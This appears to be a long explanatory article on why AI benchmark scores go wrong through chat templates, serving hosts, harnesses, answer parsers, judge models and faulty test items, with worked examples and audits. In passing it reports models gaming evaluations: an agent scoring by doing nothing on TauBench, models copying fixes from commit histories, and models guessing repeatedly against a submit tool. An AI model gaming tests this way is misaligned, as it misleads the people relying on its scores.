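*In harmony with gpt-oss* (Mavrin, 2026) describes how the harmony format works. Each message has a role, such as system, developer, user or tool. The model's messages also have a channel: "analysis" for reasoning, "commentary" for tool calls and "final" for the answer to the user. A tool call names the tool as its recipient and gives the arguments in JSON. Software that reads harmony directly can therefore use these labels to determine whether to run a tool, continue or stop.

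Most evaluation software instead uses Chat Completions, an older OpenAI format that nearly all hosting companies support. Its basic reply has a field for text and another for tool calls, but no channels. The serving system has to translate harmony into this format and translate the conversation back for the next turn. The basic format has no standard place for reasoning, so a harness that returns only the text and the tool calls deletes the reasoning that led to each call. Mavrin found no serving system that offered harmony directly or let users define tools in harmony's notation.

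### A tool channel with no tools

The template can introduce errors before the model starts writing. On the Hugging Face page for OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, a user reported that the default template lists "commentary" as a valid channel even when the request contains no tools. The user removed it for such requests and reran parts of BFCL, a benchmark of tool calling. In the mode tested, the prompt describes the functions in ordinary text and the model must write the call as its answer.

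| BFCL test | Default template | "Commentary" removed |
|---|---|---|
| Simple calls, Python | 1.8% | 36.6% |
| Simple calls, Java | 18.0% | 60.5% |
| Simple calls, JavaScript | 13.0% | 56.5% |
| Conversations with several turns | 0.2% | 14.6% |
| No suitable function | 99.9% | 93.8% |

The report calls the original results silent failures. They probably occurred because the model put its tool calls in the commentary channel and the software, which had no tools registered, returned nothing to the grader.

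The score in the last row fell because the right response there is to call no function, so an empty reply passes. The agent that did nothing on TauBench benefited from the same flaw. An evaluator who looked only at the last row would have concluded that the fix made the model worse.

The user also claimed that the default template breaks the model on nearly every task without tool calls. That goes well beyond the evidence, which comes from one benchmark of tool calling. The model did well when Epoch AI ran it on GPQA-Diamond, which involves no tools, so at least some serving setups don't have the problem. The corrected scores for simple function calls are still low, and the report doesn't establish whether the remaining shortfall comes from the model or from further faults.

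### Reproducing OpenAI's scores

SWE-bench Verified tests whether a model can find and edit the relevant code in 500 real programming problems. OpenAI published a score of 62.4% for gpt-oss-120b, but the public leaderboard lists the model at 26%. OpenAI had disclosed neither its harness nor most of its tools, so nobody could easily check what caused the 36-point difference.

Mavrin read the leaderboard logs and found that the model had called a tool named apply_patch 860 times, although the harness didn't offer one. The model had apparently learned in training to edit files with apply_patch, which comes from OpenAI's own coding software, so the calls only looked like hallucination. To find other habits like this, Mavrin gave gpt-oss-20b prompts with no tool definitions and recorded which tools it tried to call. When asked to list its tools, the model named more than 170, most of them invented.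 Mavrin compared the lists with the model's actual calls and found that it used only a handful, for running commands and for listing, searching, opening and editing files.

Mavrin then built a harness that sends and receives harmony tokens directly and ran gpt-oss-20b with these tools:

| Benchmark and reasoning setting | OpenAI's score | Mavrin's score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, high | 60.7% | 60.4% | 56.2–64.8% |
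| SWE-bench Verified, medium | 53.2% | 53.3% | 49.3–57.7% |
| AIME 2025 with tools, medium | 90.4% | 91.7% | 87.5–95.0% |

The match is good evidence that OpenAI's scores are real and that outsiders can reproduce them. It is weaker evidence about the format, because Mavrin changed several other things too. The new tools alone could account for much of the difference. OpenAI's AIME scores for gpt-oss-20b are 72.1% without tools and 90.4% with them.

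Mavrin also moved the tool definitions from the developer message, where OpenAI's documentation puts them, to the system message. The model had called the tools unreliably with the documented placement. With the definitions in the system message, the model used the directory-listing tool in 98.6% of the prompts that called for exploring a project, compared with 29.4% when no tools were defined.

The harness also let the model retry malformed calls up to ten times. At the high setting, it reran any task that overflowed the context window until the model produced a final message. These reruns could have raised the 60.4% somewhat, because a run that overflows would otherwise count as a failure. They are unlikely to explain the whole result, because the medium setting had no such reruns and matched OpenAI's score just as closely.

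The paper doesn't report a run with the same tools through Chat Completions, which would have isolated the effect of the format. It also doesn't report a score for gpt-oss-20b in the leaderboard's harness. Mavrin calls the 36-point gap for the larger model "the expected cost of harness mismatch", which is plausible, but the experiment didn't include the larger model.

### The same model at different hosts

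Settings can also fail to reach the model. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models independently, ran gpt-oss-120b 32 times on AIME 2025 at each of several hosts, always requesting high reasoning effort. *Open weight LLMs exhibit inconsistent performance across providers* (Willison, 2025) reproduces the results. Median scores were 93.3% at six hosts, 83.3% at Amazon and 80.0% at Microsoft Azure.

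Azure was running an old version of vLLM, an open-source serving system, which ignored the effort setting and ran every request at medium. After Microsoft updated vLLM, Azure's score rose to 93.3%. Every reply under the old version could have been complete and correctly formatted, so a check for unreadable outputs wouldn't have found the fault.

Amazon's low score was unexplained at the time. Epoch AI later found that Amazon's service didn't receive the effort setting when requests came through OpenRouter, which forwards requests to many hosts, and that the model performed the same at all three effort levels. This may have caused the earlier low score. The lowest score in the first set of results, 36.7%, had a different cause. The host, CompactifAI, sells compressed versions of models, so its customers really were getting a weaker model.

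Epoch AI considers bugs and instability at API providers the biggest source of evaluation errors. Besides empty replies and low token limits, it found hosts that cut replies off below their advertised limit, even when the request allowed longer ones. Some requests timed out, and a few replies repeated themselves until they hit the limit. Newer models fared worse, and hosts served GLM-4.6, then new, noticeably less well than the established Qwen3. This is a problem for evaluators because demand for independent scores is greatest just after a release.

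The ranking of causes is a practitioner's judgement based on tests of five open models and Epoch AI's own experience, without a count of errors by cause. It also covers only errors, and two scaffolds can give different scores without either being broken. Epoch AI thinks the scaffold has a larger effect on the scores of agents, as it did for Opus 4.5 on CORE-Bench.

The choice of API can affect a model's score even when the developer hosts the model. Epoch AI cites a report by MiniMax that its model scored 23 percentage points higher on TauBench through its own API than through Chat Completions. OpenAI reports a gain of up to 3% on SWE-bench Verified from its newer Responses API. Both companies have an interest in developers using their own interfaces, but the difference MiniMax reports is too large to dismiss for that reason.

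### Compatibility tests for hosts

Willison proposed a conformance suite, a standard set of tests that a host could run to show that it serves a model correctly. Language models are harder to test this way than ordinary software because they can give different outputs for the same input, even at temperature zero, so a tester can't just compare replies with a stored copy. Running whole benchmarks many times would work better but costs a lot.

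OpenAI has since added a compatibility test to the public code for gpt-oss. According to Willison, it helps hosts check that they have implemented details such as the tool-calling templates correctly. Such a test can catch a server that returns a tool call as plain text, because the tester knows a call should be there and can check its form without predicting its exact wording.

Passing it wouldn't guarantee a good score. Azure's server could have produced perfect tool calls while ignoring the effort setting, and only a benchmark comparison exposed the problem. A host could also follow OpenAI's documentation exactly and still put the tool definitions where Mavrin found they worked poorly.

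Before trusting a new host, Epoch AI tries to reproduce known scores through it, which is slow and expensive. The developer's own service is a natural reference, but evaluators may not want to send it a private benchmark. Reproducing scores also requires the developer to disclose enough about its harness, which OpenAI hadn't done for gpt-oss with tools.

### ARC-AGI-3 and the missing memory

In September 2026, a dispute over OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra raised the question of whether a harness can be faulty when it does exactly what its makers intended. The test was ARC-AGI-3, a set of simple turn-based games from the nonprofit ARC Prize. The player sees a grid of coloured cells and has a few possible actions, but must work out the rules and the goal without instructions. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) reports that people can solve all the games, while the best model in March 2026 scored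 0.5%.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the model's results on games that are not public. ARC Prize ran it with its own standard harness and with a "provider adapter", which uses OpenAI's features for managing long conversations:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider adapter | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | +35.9 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | +39.1 |
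| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | +45.1 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | +59.8 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | +80.5 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | +61.5 |

The widely quoted figures, 62.7% and 99.9%, are the best results in each column and come from different effort levels. At the same effort level, the gap is between 36 and 81 percentage points.

OpenAI had described the cause in July, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). The official harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every action, but kept its past moves and the short notes in its replies. Once the conversation passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest messages. OpenAI's version kept the reasoning and summarised old messages instead of dropping them, a method called compaction. Together, the two changes raised the score of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, from 13.3% to 38.3%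 on the public games, with about a sixth of the output tokens.

Deleted reasoning probably doesn't explain all of the adapter's gains. With effort set to "none", Astra should have had little or no private reasoning to delete, yet the adapter still raised its score by 61.5 points. Compaction may account for much of that gain.

Misread answers can explain very little of the gap. According to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Benchmarking Harness*, the software accepts either the name of an action in ordinary text or a JSON object, and it prompts the model again if the JSON is invalid. ARC Prize had also argued in March that neither the API format nor the display of the grid was holding models back. Its evidence was a variant of one game on which Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.0% without a special harness and 97.1% with one built at Duke University. This is convincing evidence that a model can read the grid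 and send a move, but it doesn't show that a model can do without its earlier reasoning.

The format of the conversation did matter in a broader sense, since the standard harness stripped out reasoning between turns. Better parsing couldn't recover the lost points, because the model had chosen different moves.

The scoring rule may also have made the gap look larger. For each completed level, ARC-AGI-3 calculates

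level score = (human actions ÷ model actions)²

with the ratio capped at 1.15. A model that needs twice as many actions as the human baseline gets 25% for the level. One that finished every level with 26% more actions than the baseline would score about 63% overall. Astra's 62.7% therefore needn't mean that it failed more than a third of the games.

### How each side justified its number

OpenAI argued that its settings match how people use its models. It trains them to keep their reasoning as a conversation continues, and its products ChatGPT and Codex work the same way. A footnote in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* adds that the changes don't specifically target ARC-AGI-3.

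ARC Prize wanted every model to play through the same minimal interface so that scores would be comparable. It also thinks a future system with general intelligence should be able to manage under these conditions. The harness carries the model's whole visible reply forward to the next turn, so a model that takes good notes can keep what it needs.

Both arguments are reasonable, but ARC Prize's comparison with people favours the adapter on this point. Its human testers could remember their thinking from one move to the next. A model in the standard harness is more like a player who forgets everything after each move except what they wrote down. But ARC Prize can't see the state that the adapter preserves, which makes it harder to know exactly what the test measures.

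ARC Prize's position had already changed by September. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet ruled out harnesses built for the benchmark but accepted general settings open to every API user. He acknowledged "a potential parity issue" when companies use different settings, but considered this acceptable if the settings and cost are clear. ARC Prize's testing policy now allows both conditions, with separate, labelled results.

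Readers can easily lose track of which harness produced a score. OpenAI's launch table put Astra's 99.9%, obtained with OpenAI's settings, next to GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the standard harness. Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, points out that many outlets repeated the comparison, including the one that published the article. With the standard harness for both models, the score rises from 7.8% to 62.7%. With OpenAI's settings for both, it rises from roughly 38.3% to 99.9%, though the first figure comes from the public games and the second from the non-public ones. The article's title therefore overstates the harness's effect. The harness explains the difference between Astra's two scores, but Astra scored far higher than its predecessor in either setup.

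The choice of harness still affects which company appears to lead. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) gives scores in the standard harness of 81.2% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, 70.3% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 49.8% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon. With a provider adapter, GPT-6.2 Astra reaches 100% and Gemini 97.5%. ARC Prize's *Results* lists 97.72% for Claude, presumably also with an adapter. With these higher scores, Claude trails GPT-6.2 Astra by about two points instead of leading it by 11, and Gemini is almost level with Claude instead of 31 points behind.

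## Tests that separate a format mismatch from a real change

When a new model scores lower than the old one on an exam, or refuses more requests, five checks can show whether the format explains the difference. They are ordered by how much work they take, starting with the least. The first three use only stored outputs, so an evaluator can do them even after the provider has withdrawn the old model.

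| Check | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Count the unreadable outputs of each model | The largest effect they could have on the score | What they contain, and whether the readable outputs have the right labels |
| 2. Regrade the stored outputs with a second parser | Whether the first parser missed answers | Errors that both parsers make |
| 3. Read a random sample | Whether the outputs are answers, refusals, cut-off replies or nonsense | Rare cases, and what the model would have written in another format |
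| 4. Rerun with only the format instruction changed | Whether the instruction affects the score | Faults elsewhere in the software |
| 5. Rerun with a repaired interface | Whether the software held the model back | Which repair mattered, if there were several |

### Checking the stored outputs

The evaluator should count unreadable outputs by model, task and cause. Empty replies, server errors, replies that hit the token limit and complete replies in an unexpected form point to different faults. Most APIs return a reason for stopping, which identifies the replies that hit the limit.

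A low count of unreadable answers doesn't prove that the grader is working. *BERT-as-a-Judge* divides each model's lost accuracy into answers the software couldn't read and answers it read but wrongly rejected. On open maths questions, strict grading understated Llama-3 70B's accuracy by 30.4 points, and unreadable answers accounted for 29.0 of them. On questions about a given passage, it understated Gemma-3 4B's accuracy by 30.8 points, although the software could read nearly every answer. The rejected answers were often right but wordier than the answer key.

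For regrading, the second parser should work differently from the first. If the first reads only the last line, the second could search the whole reply. The evaluator should apply it to both the old and new models, because it may raise the old model's score too. *Finding Answers in Thought Matters* (Jo, Lee and colleagues, 2025) compared several extraction rules on MMLU. Among three sizes of Qwen3, the 8B model came first and the 14B model last under a strict rule. When the rule accepted a few more phrasings, the 14B model came first and the 8B model last.

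A lenient parser can also return answers that the model never gave. In the same study, 6.2% of Qwen3-8B's replies ended before the model had finished reasoning. A rule that takes the last single capital letter still extracted an option from about 96% of these, and most of those options were wrong. Setting unfinished replies aside before running any parser is therefore safer.

If regrading with a second parser removes the difference between the models, the new model wrote the answers and the first parser missed them. If the difference remains, someone has to read the replies to find out whether the answers are missing or both parsers overlooked them.

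The reader needs a random sample of outputs, because the oddest ones attract attention and may not be typical. Ideally the reader doesn't know which model wrote each output and records an answer only if the model committed to one. A reader who finds no refusals in a random sample of 30 can't rule out that about 10% of all the outputs are refusals. With a sample of 300, the figure is about 1%. The sample should include some outputs that the parser accepted, since a parser can extract the wrong answer without reporting a failure.

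### A worked example

Two hypothetical models each receive the same 1,000 harmless requests. The old model gives 40 clear refusals and 10 unreadable outputs, and the new one gives 45 clear refusals and 95 unreadable outputs. The harness counts unreadable outputs as refusals, so it reports a refusal rate of 5% for the old model and 14% for the new one, which makes the new model seem almost three times as likely to refuse.

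The counts alone give only a range for each model:

lowest possible rate = clear refusals ÷ all outputs

highest possible rate = (clear refusals + unreadable outputs) ÷ all outputs

The range is 4–5% for the old model and 4.5–14% for the new one. Because the ranges overlap, the counts don't even establish that refusals increased. There are few enough unreadable outputs here for someone to read them all:

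| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Clear refusals | 40 | 45 |
| Unreadable outputs that were refusals | 1 | 5 |
| Unreadable outputs that were answers | 9 | 80 |
| Unreadable outputs that were truncated | 0 | 10 |
| Refusal rate | 4.1% | 5–6% |

The new model's rate is 5% if none of the truncated replies would have become refusals and 6% if all of them would. The increase is therefore 0.9 to 1.9 points rather than 9. With 1,000 outputs per model, an increase of 0.9 points could easily be chance, and 1.9 would be borderline.

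The rise in unreadable outputs from 1% to 9.5% is much too large to be due to chance. The new model changed mainly in how it writes its answers. That matters to anyone whose software uses the same parser, but it is weak evidence about the model's willingness to help.

Dropping the unreadable outputs would have given refusal rates of 4.0% and 5.0%, which is nearly right. This would have worked only because about the same share of unreadable outputs were refusals as of readable ones. If the new model had started refusing in words the software couldn't read, all 95 of its unreadable outputs could have been refusals. Its true refusal rate would then have been 14%, but dropping those outputs would still have given 5.0%.

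### Running the models again

In the fourth check, the evaluator runs both models with the original format instruction and a new one, keeping the questions, sampling settings and token limit the same. This requires new runs because stored outputs can't show what a model would have written under different instructions. Suppose the old model scores 80% with either instruction, while the new model rises from 62% to 80%. The original instruction then caused the difference. If the scores instead rise from 80% to 88% and from 62% to 70%, the new instruction is better for both models, but the 18-point difference between them remains unexplained.

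The evaluator should grade all four sets of outputs both strictly and leniently, to separate changes in presentation from changes in the answers. Changing the prompt can have a larger effect than changing the parser, as it did for Phi-4-Reasoning and three other models.

Repeating the original test at the same time is also useful, because a hosted model's score can change between runs, as Claude Sonnet 4.6's did in Fan's long-schema test. Without the repeat, a drop between runs would look like an effect of the new instruction.

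If a new format instruction doesn't change the score, the format may not have been the problem, or the model may have ignored the instruction. Counting the replies that follow the instruction distinguishes the two.

The fifth check covers the rest of the software, such as the chat template, message boundaries, token limit and tool definitions. It's best to repair one thing at a time, which Mavrin didn't do in the gpt-oss runs.

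Testers also need to run the old model with the repaired interface, because a repair may add retries or better tools that would help any model. Epoch AI warns on its *SWE-bench Verified* page that it significantly upgraded its scaffold in February 2026, so anyone comparing a January score with a March score is comparing two scaffolds as well as two models.

A difference that remains after all five checks is good evidence that the model's performance has changed. The cause may still be a change in habit, such as reasoning less before answering, and faults in the test questions may also contribute.

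### What dropping unreadable outputs can hide

*Towards Robust Numerical Claim Verification* (Aarnes and Setty, 2026) gives a real example of the problem with dropping outputs. The models read a claim and some evidence, then reply in JSON with a label of true or false. To test whether the models check the numbers, the researchers altered the numbers, for example changing an unemployment rate of 3.5% to six percent.

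One prompt for Qwen3-8B included short examples of claims with wrong numbers. The strict parser rejected 3,599 of the model's 6,175 replies (58.3%), mostly because they contained text besides the JSON. A relaxed parser that accepted a label anywhere in the reply left 115 unreadable (1.9%). Accuracy among the readable replies rose from 85.7% to 90.2%, which implies that about 93.5% of the recovered replies were right. The strict parser had therefore been discarding replies that were more accurate, on average, than the ones it kept.

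But the effect depended on the kind of claim:

| Claim | Right answer | Strict parser | Relaxed parser |
|---|---|---|---|
| True, with the number changed to make it false | False | 72.2% | 78.5% |
| False, with the number altered | False | 91.3% | 94.6% |
| True, unaltered | True | 76.2% | 73.9% |
| True, with the number reworded but still true | True | 79.1% | 71.5% |

Counting the longer replies that the strict parser had discarded raised accuracy on false claims and lowered it on true ones, so those replies probably leaned towards "false". The prompt may have caused this bias, since its examples all showed why a claim was wrong. Most claims in the test were false, so the bias raised the overall score. Discarding the replies had hidden both the extra correct answers and the bias.

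How an evaluation treats unreadable outputs can also determine which model scores higher. Aarnes and Setty compared the original Qwen3-8B with a version they had trained on altered claims, using 750 claims from another dataset, AVeriTeC. The original model gave no readable label for 281 of them, while the trained model always gave one.

| Treatment of unreadable replies | Original model | Trained model |
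|---|---|---|
| Drop them | 95.3% | 93.2% |
| Use only claims for which both models gave a readable label | 95.3% | 94.2% |
| Count them as wrong | 59.6% | 93.2% |

The original model scores two points higher than the trained model if its unreadable replies are dropped, and 34 points lower if they count as wrong. It could score as high as 97.1% if every unreadable reply was right, so these results can't show which model judges claims better. Aarnes and Setty reasonably describe the benefit of training here as better coverage (more readable labels) rather than better accuracy.

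For some Spanish claims, the bounds show that format errors can't account for the whole difference between the models. The original model gave readable labels for only 175 of the 717 claims that the researchers had changed from true to false, and 73.7% of those labels were right. Even if every unreadable reply had been right, the original model would have scored 93.6%, below the trained model's 97.1%.

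Aarnes and Setty write that the original model's true score lies between 18.0%, which counts unreadable replies as wrong, and 73.7%, which drops them. That range holds only if the unreadable replies were no more accurate than the readable ones. When they regraded the other prompt, they found that the unreadable replies were more accurate, so the upper limit should be 93.6%, which counts every unreadable reply as correct.

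### Correcting for a judge's errors

If there are too many outputs to read, a judge model can label them, and people can label a smaller calibration set to measure its errors. Sensitivity is the share of real refusals that the judge labels as refusals. Specificity is the share of other outputs that it correctly labels as something else. The observed refusal rate includes both correct and mistaken labels:

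observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Solving this for the true rate, as *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) does, gives a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for screening tests:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose 50 of 1,000 outputs are refusals, and the judge has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 96%. It finds 45 of the refusals but also mislabels 38 of the other 950 outputs, so the measured refusal rate is 8.3%. The correction gives (0.083 + 0.96 − 1) ÷ (0.90 + 0.96 − 1) = 0.043 ÷ 0.86 = 5.0%. Nearly half of the judge's refusal labels are wrong, although it labels 95.7% of the outputs correctly.

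The same formula works for accuracy, with correct answers in place of refusals. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a judge with 90% sensitivity and 70% specificity. This judge overestimates a model's accuracy if the true value is below 75% and underestimates it if the true value is above 75%.

The correction depends heavily on the calibration set. If people had labelled only 100 non-refusals to estimate the specificity of 96%, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 90% to 98%. With 98%, the corrected refusal rate in the example above would be 7.2%. With 92%, it would be 0.4%, and with 90% it would be negative, which is impossible. Lee, Zeng and colleagues calculate the uncertainty as

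variance = [*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + (1 − *t*)² × *c*(1 − *c*)/*m*₀ + *t*² × *s*(1 − *s*)/*m*₁] ÷ (*s* + *c* − 1)²

Here *p* is the observed rate, *t* the corrected rate, *s* the sensitivity, *c* the specificity and *n* the number of outputs the judge labelled. People labelled *m*₀ non-refusals and *m*₁ refusals. With 100 of each, the corrected rate in the example is 5.0%, plus or minus about 4.7 percentage points. With 1,000 non-refusals, the margin shrinks to 2.4 points, while adding refusals barely reduces it. When refusals are rare, most labelling time is therefore better spent on non-refusals. Lee, Zeng and colleagues suggest labelling about ten of each kind first, then using the results to decide how to divide the rest.

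*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) applies the correction to GPT-5.4's judgements of whether pairs from different reviewers were similar. In a calibration set of 164 pairs, GPT-5.4 correctly labelled 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones. At these error rates, the correction would change an observed similarity rate of 10% to 8.1%. The study applies the same error rates to 65,704 pairs, which assumes that they hold throughout.

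A judge that misses most cases can make a problem seem absent. *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of AI agents that handle transactions, estimates its judge's sensitivity at about 20% and points out that a rate near zero from such a judge gives almost no information about the true rate. The correction formula turns an observed zero into a corrected zero, which looks more certain than it is. If this judge flagged none of 100 outputs and never raised false alarms, as many as 15% could still be defective.

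Comparisons between models carry another risk. Lee, Zeng and colleagues show that the correction still works when the calibration set contains a different mix of right and wrong answers from the test. This holds if the judge's error rates depend only on whether an answer is right, but a model's style may also affect them. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, tested this with two judges and two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on questions from MMLU-Pro. The table gives Gemma's accuracy minus Qwen's, in percentage points:

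| Subject and judge | True difference | Uncorrected | Corrected with shared error rates | Corrected with labels for each model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths, Mistral Large | +0.3 | −4.6 | −8.9 | −0.9 |
| Maths, Gemma 4 31B | +0.3 | −3.8 | −5.7 | −0.8 |
| Biology, Mistral Large | +4.8 | −12.7 | −33.0 | +14.9 |
| Biology, Gemma 4 31B | +4.8 | −11.5 | −21.8 | +13.7 |

In biology, Gemma was the better model, but the shared correction put it far behind, with a confidence interval that excluded zero. Both judges were much worse at grading Gemma's biology answers than Qwen's. For Mistral Large, sensitivity + specificity − 1 was only 0.094 on Gemma's answers, where zero means chance performance. The correction divides by this number, so a low value greatly magnifies any error.

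The last column uses another method, PPI++, which starts from the share of answers that people marked correct for each model and uses the judge only to refine it. It got the direction right in biology, but its estimate of the difference was almost three times too large. Fiedler recommends reporting the judge's sensitivity and specificity for each model and making a weaker claim if they are poor or differ a lot between models. This matters especially for format changes because a new style of reply can mislead the judge, which happened with long, hedged replies in the survey-question audit.

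### Finding faulty questions from the pattern of results

All five checks can fail to explain a low score if the test itself is faulty. Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, look for suspect questions in a table that records which models got which questions right. They assume that a benchmark measures one ability and that a more able model has a better chance on every question. They then calculate three statistics for each question:

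- Item-total correlation measures whether the models that get the question right also tend to have high total scores.
- Tetrachoric correlation measures whether the models that get it right also tend to get another question right. It treats each result as a hidden continuous score that falls above or below a threshold, and the researchers average it over all the other questions.
- The scalability coefficient adds up how strongly the question's results vary with those of every other question and compares the sum with what chance would produce.

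If strong models fail a question that weak ones pass, the question or its grading may be faulty. For one GSM8K question, the grader accepted "$7" but rejected "$7.00". The question gave prices with two decimal places, so models that copied its notation were marked wrong.

Experts reviewed the 50 questions that the method ranked as most suspicious in each of nine benchmarks. In the benchmark where the method worked best, 84% of those questions were faulty. In GSM8K, the expert found 16 invalid questions that an earlier manual revision had missed.

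The method also flagged a request in AIR-Bench, a safety benchmark, for a story about a scheming South Asian "bird", slang for a woman. Models that misunderstood the word and wrote about actual birds scored better, because their misunderstanding counted as safe behaviour.

A negative correlation is only a reason to look more closely, because a benchmark may test several skills, and a model that is strong in one can be weak in another. The method needs results from many models, and Truong and colleagues recommend 60 to 80 from at least ten organisations. It can't detect a question that the grader marks wrong for every model, because there is no variation to correlate. It may also miss format errors that mainly affect weak models, because these errors make the question seem especially good at separating strong models from weak ones.

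### OpenAI's audits of coding benchmarks

Coding benchmarks grade solutions with hidden software tests, which can require details that the task never mentions. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) reported an audit of 138 of the benchmark's 500 tasks. At least six software engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in 82 of the 138 (59.4%). That rate doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI audited only tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. The 82 faulty tasks make up 16.4% of the full set.

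OpenAI later reviewed SWE-Bench Pro, the benchmark it had recommended as a replacement. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. AI agents investigated these, and a researcher made the final judgment that 200 were broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark. Five engineers also reviewed each flagged task, and their review put the number at 249, or 34.1%. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation.

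The two audits found several kinds of fault, which affect scores differently:

| Fault | Example or explanation | Effect on the score |
|---|---|---|
| The tests demand an unstated detail | The tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name the task doesn't mention | Rejects code that works |
| The tests check unstated functions | The task describes one of three fixes, but the tests check all three | Rejects code that does what the task asked |
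| The tests check too little | An incomplete fix passes | Accepts faulty code |
| The task description is misleading | It points to behaviour that the tests reject | Rejects code that follows the description |
| The model has seen the solution | The model remembers the original fix from training | Accepts recall as skill |

Failures on tests that require an unstated detail are the closest to format errors, because the code does the job and only its form is unexpected. A more lenient test could accept these solutions. Of the 138 audited tasks in SWE-bench Verified, 35.5% had such tests. Another 18.8% had tests for functions that the task didn't describe. The submitted code lacks those functions, so the remedy is to correct the task or remove the extra tests.

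Memory can help a model pass a test that requires an unstated detail. One task required a parameter called `edit_only`, which wasn't explicitly specified in the description. GPT-5.2 recalled in its reasoning that the parameter had been added around version 4.1 of the software. A model that wrote equally good code without this knowledge would fail, and its failure would look like weaker coding ability.

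The choice of tasks also affects which faults an audit can find. The SWE-bench Verified audit covered only tasks that o3 often failed, so it was unlikely to find tests that are too easy to pass. The SWE-Bench Pro review screened the whole public set, and the engineers found such tests in 9.4% of the tasks.

An independent audit described in *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* classified 15–24% of the benchmark's tasks as unsolvable, partly because some tests require exact class names. OpenAI's estimates are higher, but they also include solvable tasks whose tests are too lenient.

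Models can pass broken tasks. The best models passed 80.3% of SWE-Bench Pro's public tasks. If 27.4% of the tasks are broken, only 72.6% are sound, so at least 7.7 points of that score came from broken tasks. If the engineers' figure of 34.1% is right, at least 14.4 points did. Some of these passes may come from lenient tests and others from correct guesses or memory. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* adds that Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' commit histories.

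## Designing prompts, answer channels and graders to prevent the error

Some of SWE-bench Verified's tests rejected working code because the task description left out a name that the tests required. An evaluator who notices the gap before the run can fix it by adding one line, but finding it later may take an audit by several engineers. Preventing most format errors similarly takes much less work than tracing them, although every preventive measure has drawbacks.

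### Stating the form and precision

Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from January 2026, recommends that the task description make clear everything the grader checks. An audit of Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of technical tasks such as building a Linux kernel, showed that if a task requires a script without naming a file path, but the tests look for it at a particular path, a capable agent can fail through no fault of its own. METR found tasks in its own benchmark whose instructions were to reach a certain score, while the grader required agents to exceed it. Claude followed the instructions and scored lower than models that ignored them.

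A prompt should also give the number of decimal places, and the grader should accept any answer that is right to that precision. CORE-Bench's grader rejected "96.12" because it expected "96.124991…". For the question about eight pencils, the instruction "give the total in dollars, as a number without a currency sign" would be enough.

Each added rule is another one a model can break, and long instructions can themselves cause format errors, as they did in Cho's test of Gemini 2.5 Flash. A very specific answer format may give away part of the answer, as when asking for "a whole number of dollars" rules out $4.50. Using one format for the whole test reveals less about any single question.

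Anthropic recommends writing a reference solution for each task and running it through the graders. If it passes, this shows that the task can be solved and that the graders accept at least one right answer. Evaluators can also submit a right answer in slightly different notation to check whether a grader is too strict, and a wrong answer in perfect form to check whether it is too lenient. If a leading model fails all of many attempts at a task, Anthropic considers a broken task the most likely explanation.

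Complex answers remain hard to grade even when the prompt specifies a form. *ATLAS* (2025), a benchmark of about 800 hard science problems from Shanghai AI Laboratory, uses judge models because many answers contain several parts or long formulas. In a sample of 200 judge explanations for rejected answers, 11.0% concerned a mismatch in format, structure or functional form. Some of those answers may have been right, but the category also includes formulas of the wrong kind, so the figure doesn't estimate grading errors.

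### A separate channel for the answer

Many extraction errors occur because the software searches for an answer in text that also contains reasoning. The harness can avoid the search by giving the model a tool, often named "submit", that takes the answer as its input. The model works through the pencil question in prose and then calls the tool with "4". The grader reads only that input, so it can't pick up the 50 from "50 cents each". The model also finishes reasoning before it formats anything, which avoids most of the harm a required format can do.

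A simpler alternative is to have the model put its answer in a marked block at the end of the reply. In *ATLAS*, models solve the problem step by step and then put their final answers in JSON. Five of the six models checked for extraction errors produced no invalid JSON, and the sixth produced invalid JSON in 0.08% of replies.

A submit tool works only if tool calls reach the harness. If the server puts them in the wrong place, every answer is lost, so the evaluator should run a conformance test on the server first. Some models will write the answer in ordinary text and stop without calling the tool. The harness should record this as "no submission", because it is neither a wrong answer nor a refusal. The evaluator should also state in the prompt whether a later submission replaces an earlier one. If the tool reports whether each submission is correct, a model can keep guessing until one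 is.

### A schema check and one retry

A schema is a machine-readable description of the permitted form, such as a rule that the answer must be a number. The harness can check a reply against the schema immediately, while it can still prompt the model to correct the form. It can also force the form through constrained decoding, but this can hide refusals.

A schema that allows only the letters A to D hides refusals just as first-token scoring does, because the model has to produce a letter even if it would have declined. A free-text field doesn't solve the problem, because a JSON object with "I can't help with that" in its answer field is still valid, and the grader would count it as a wrong answer.

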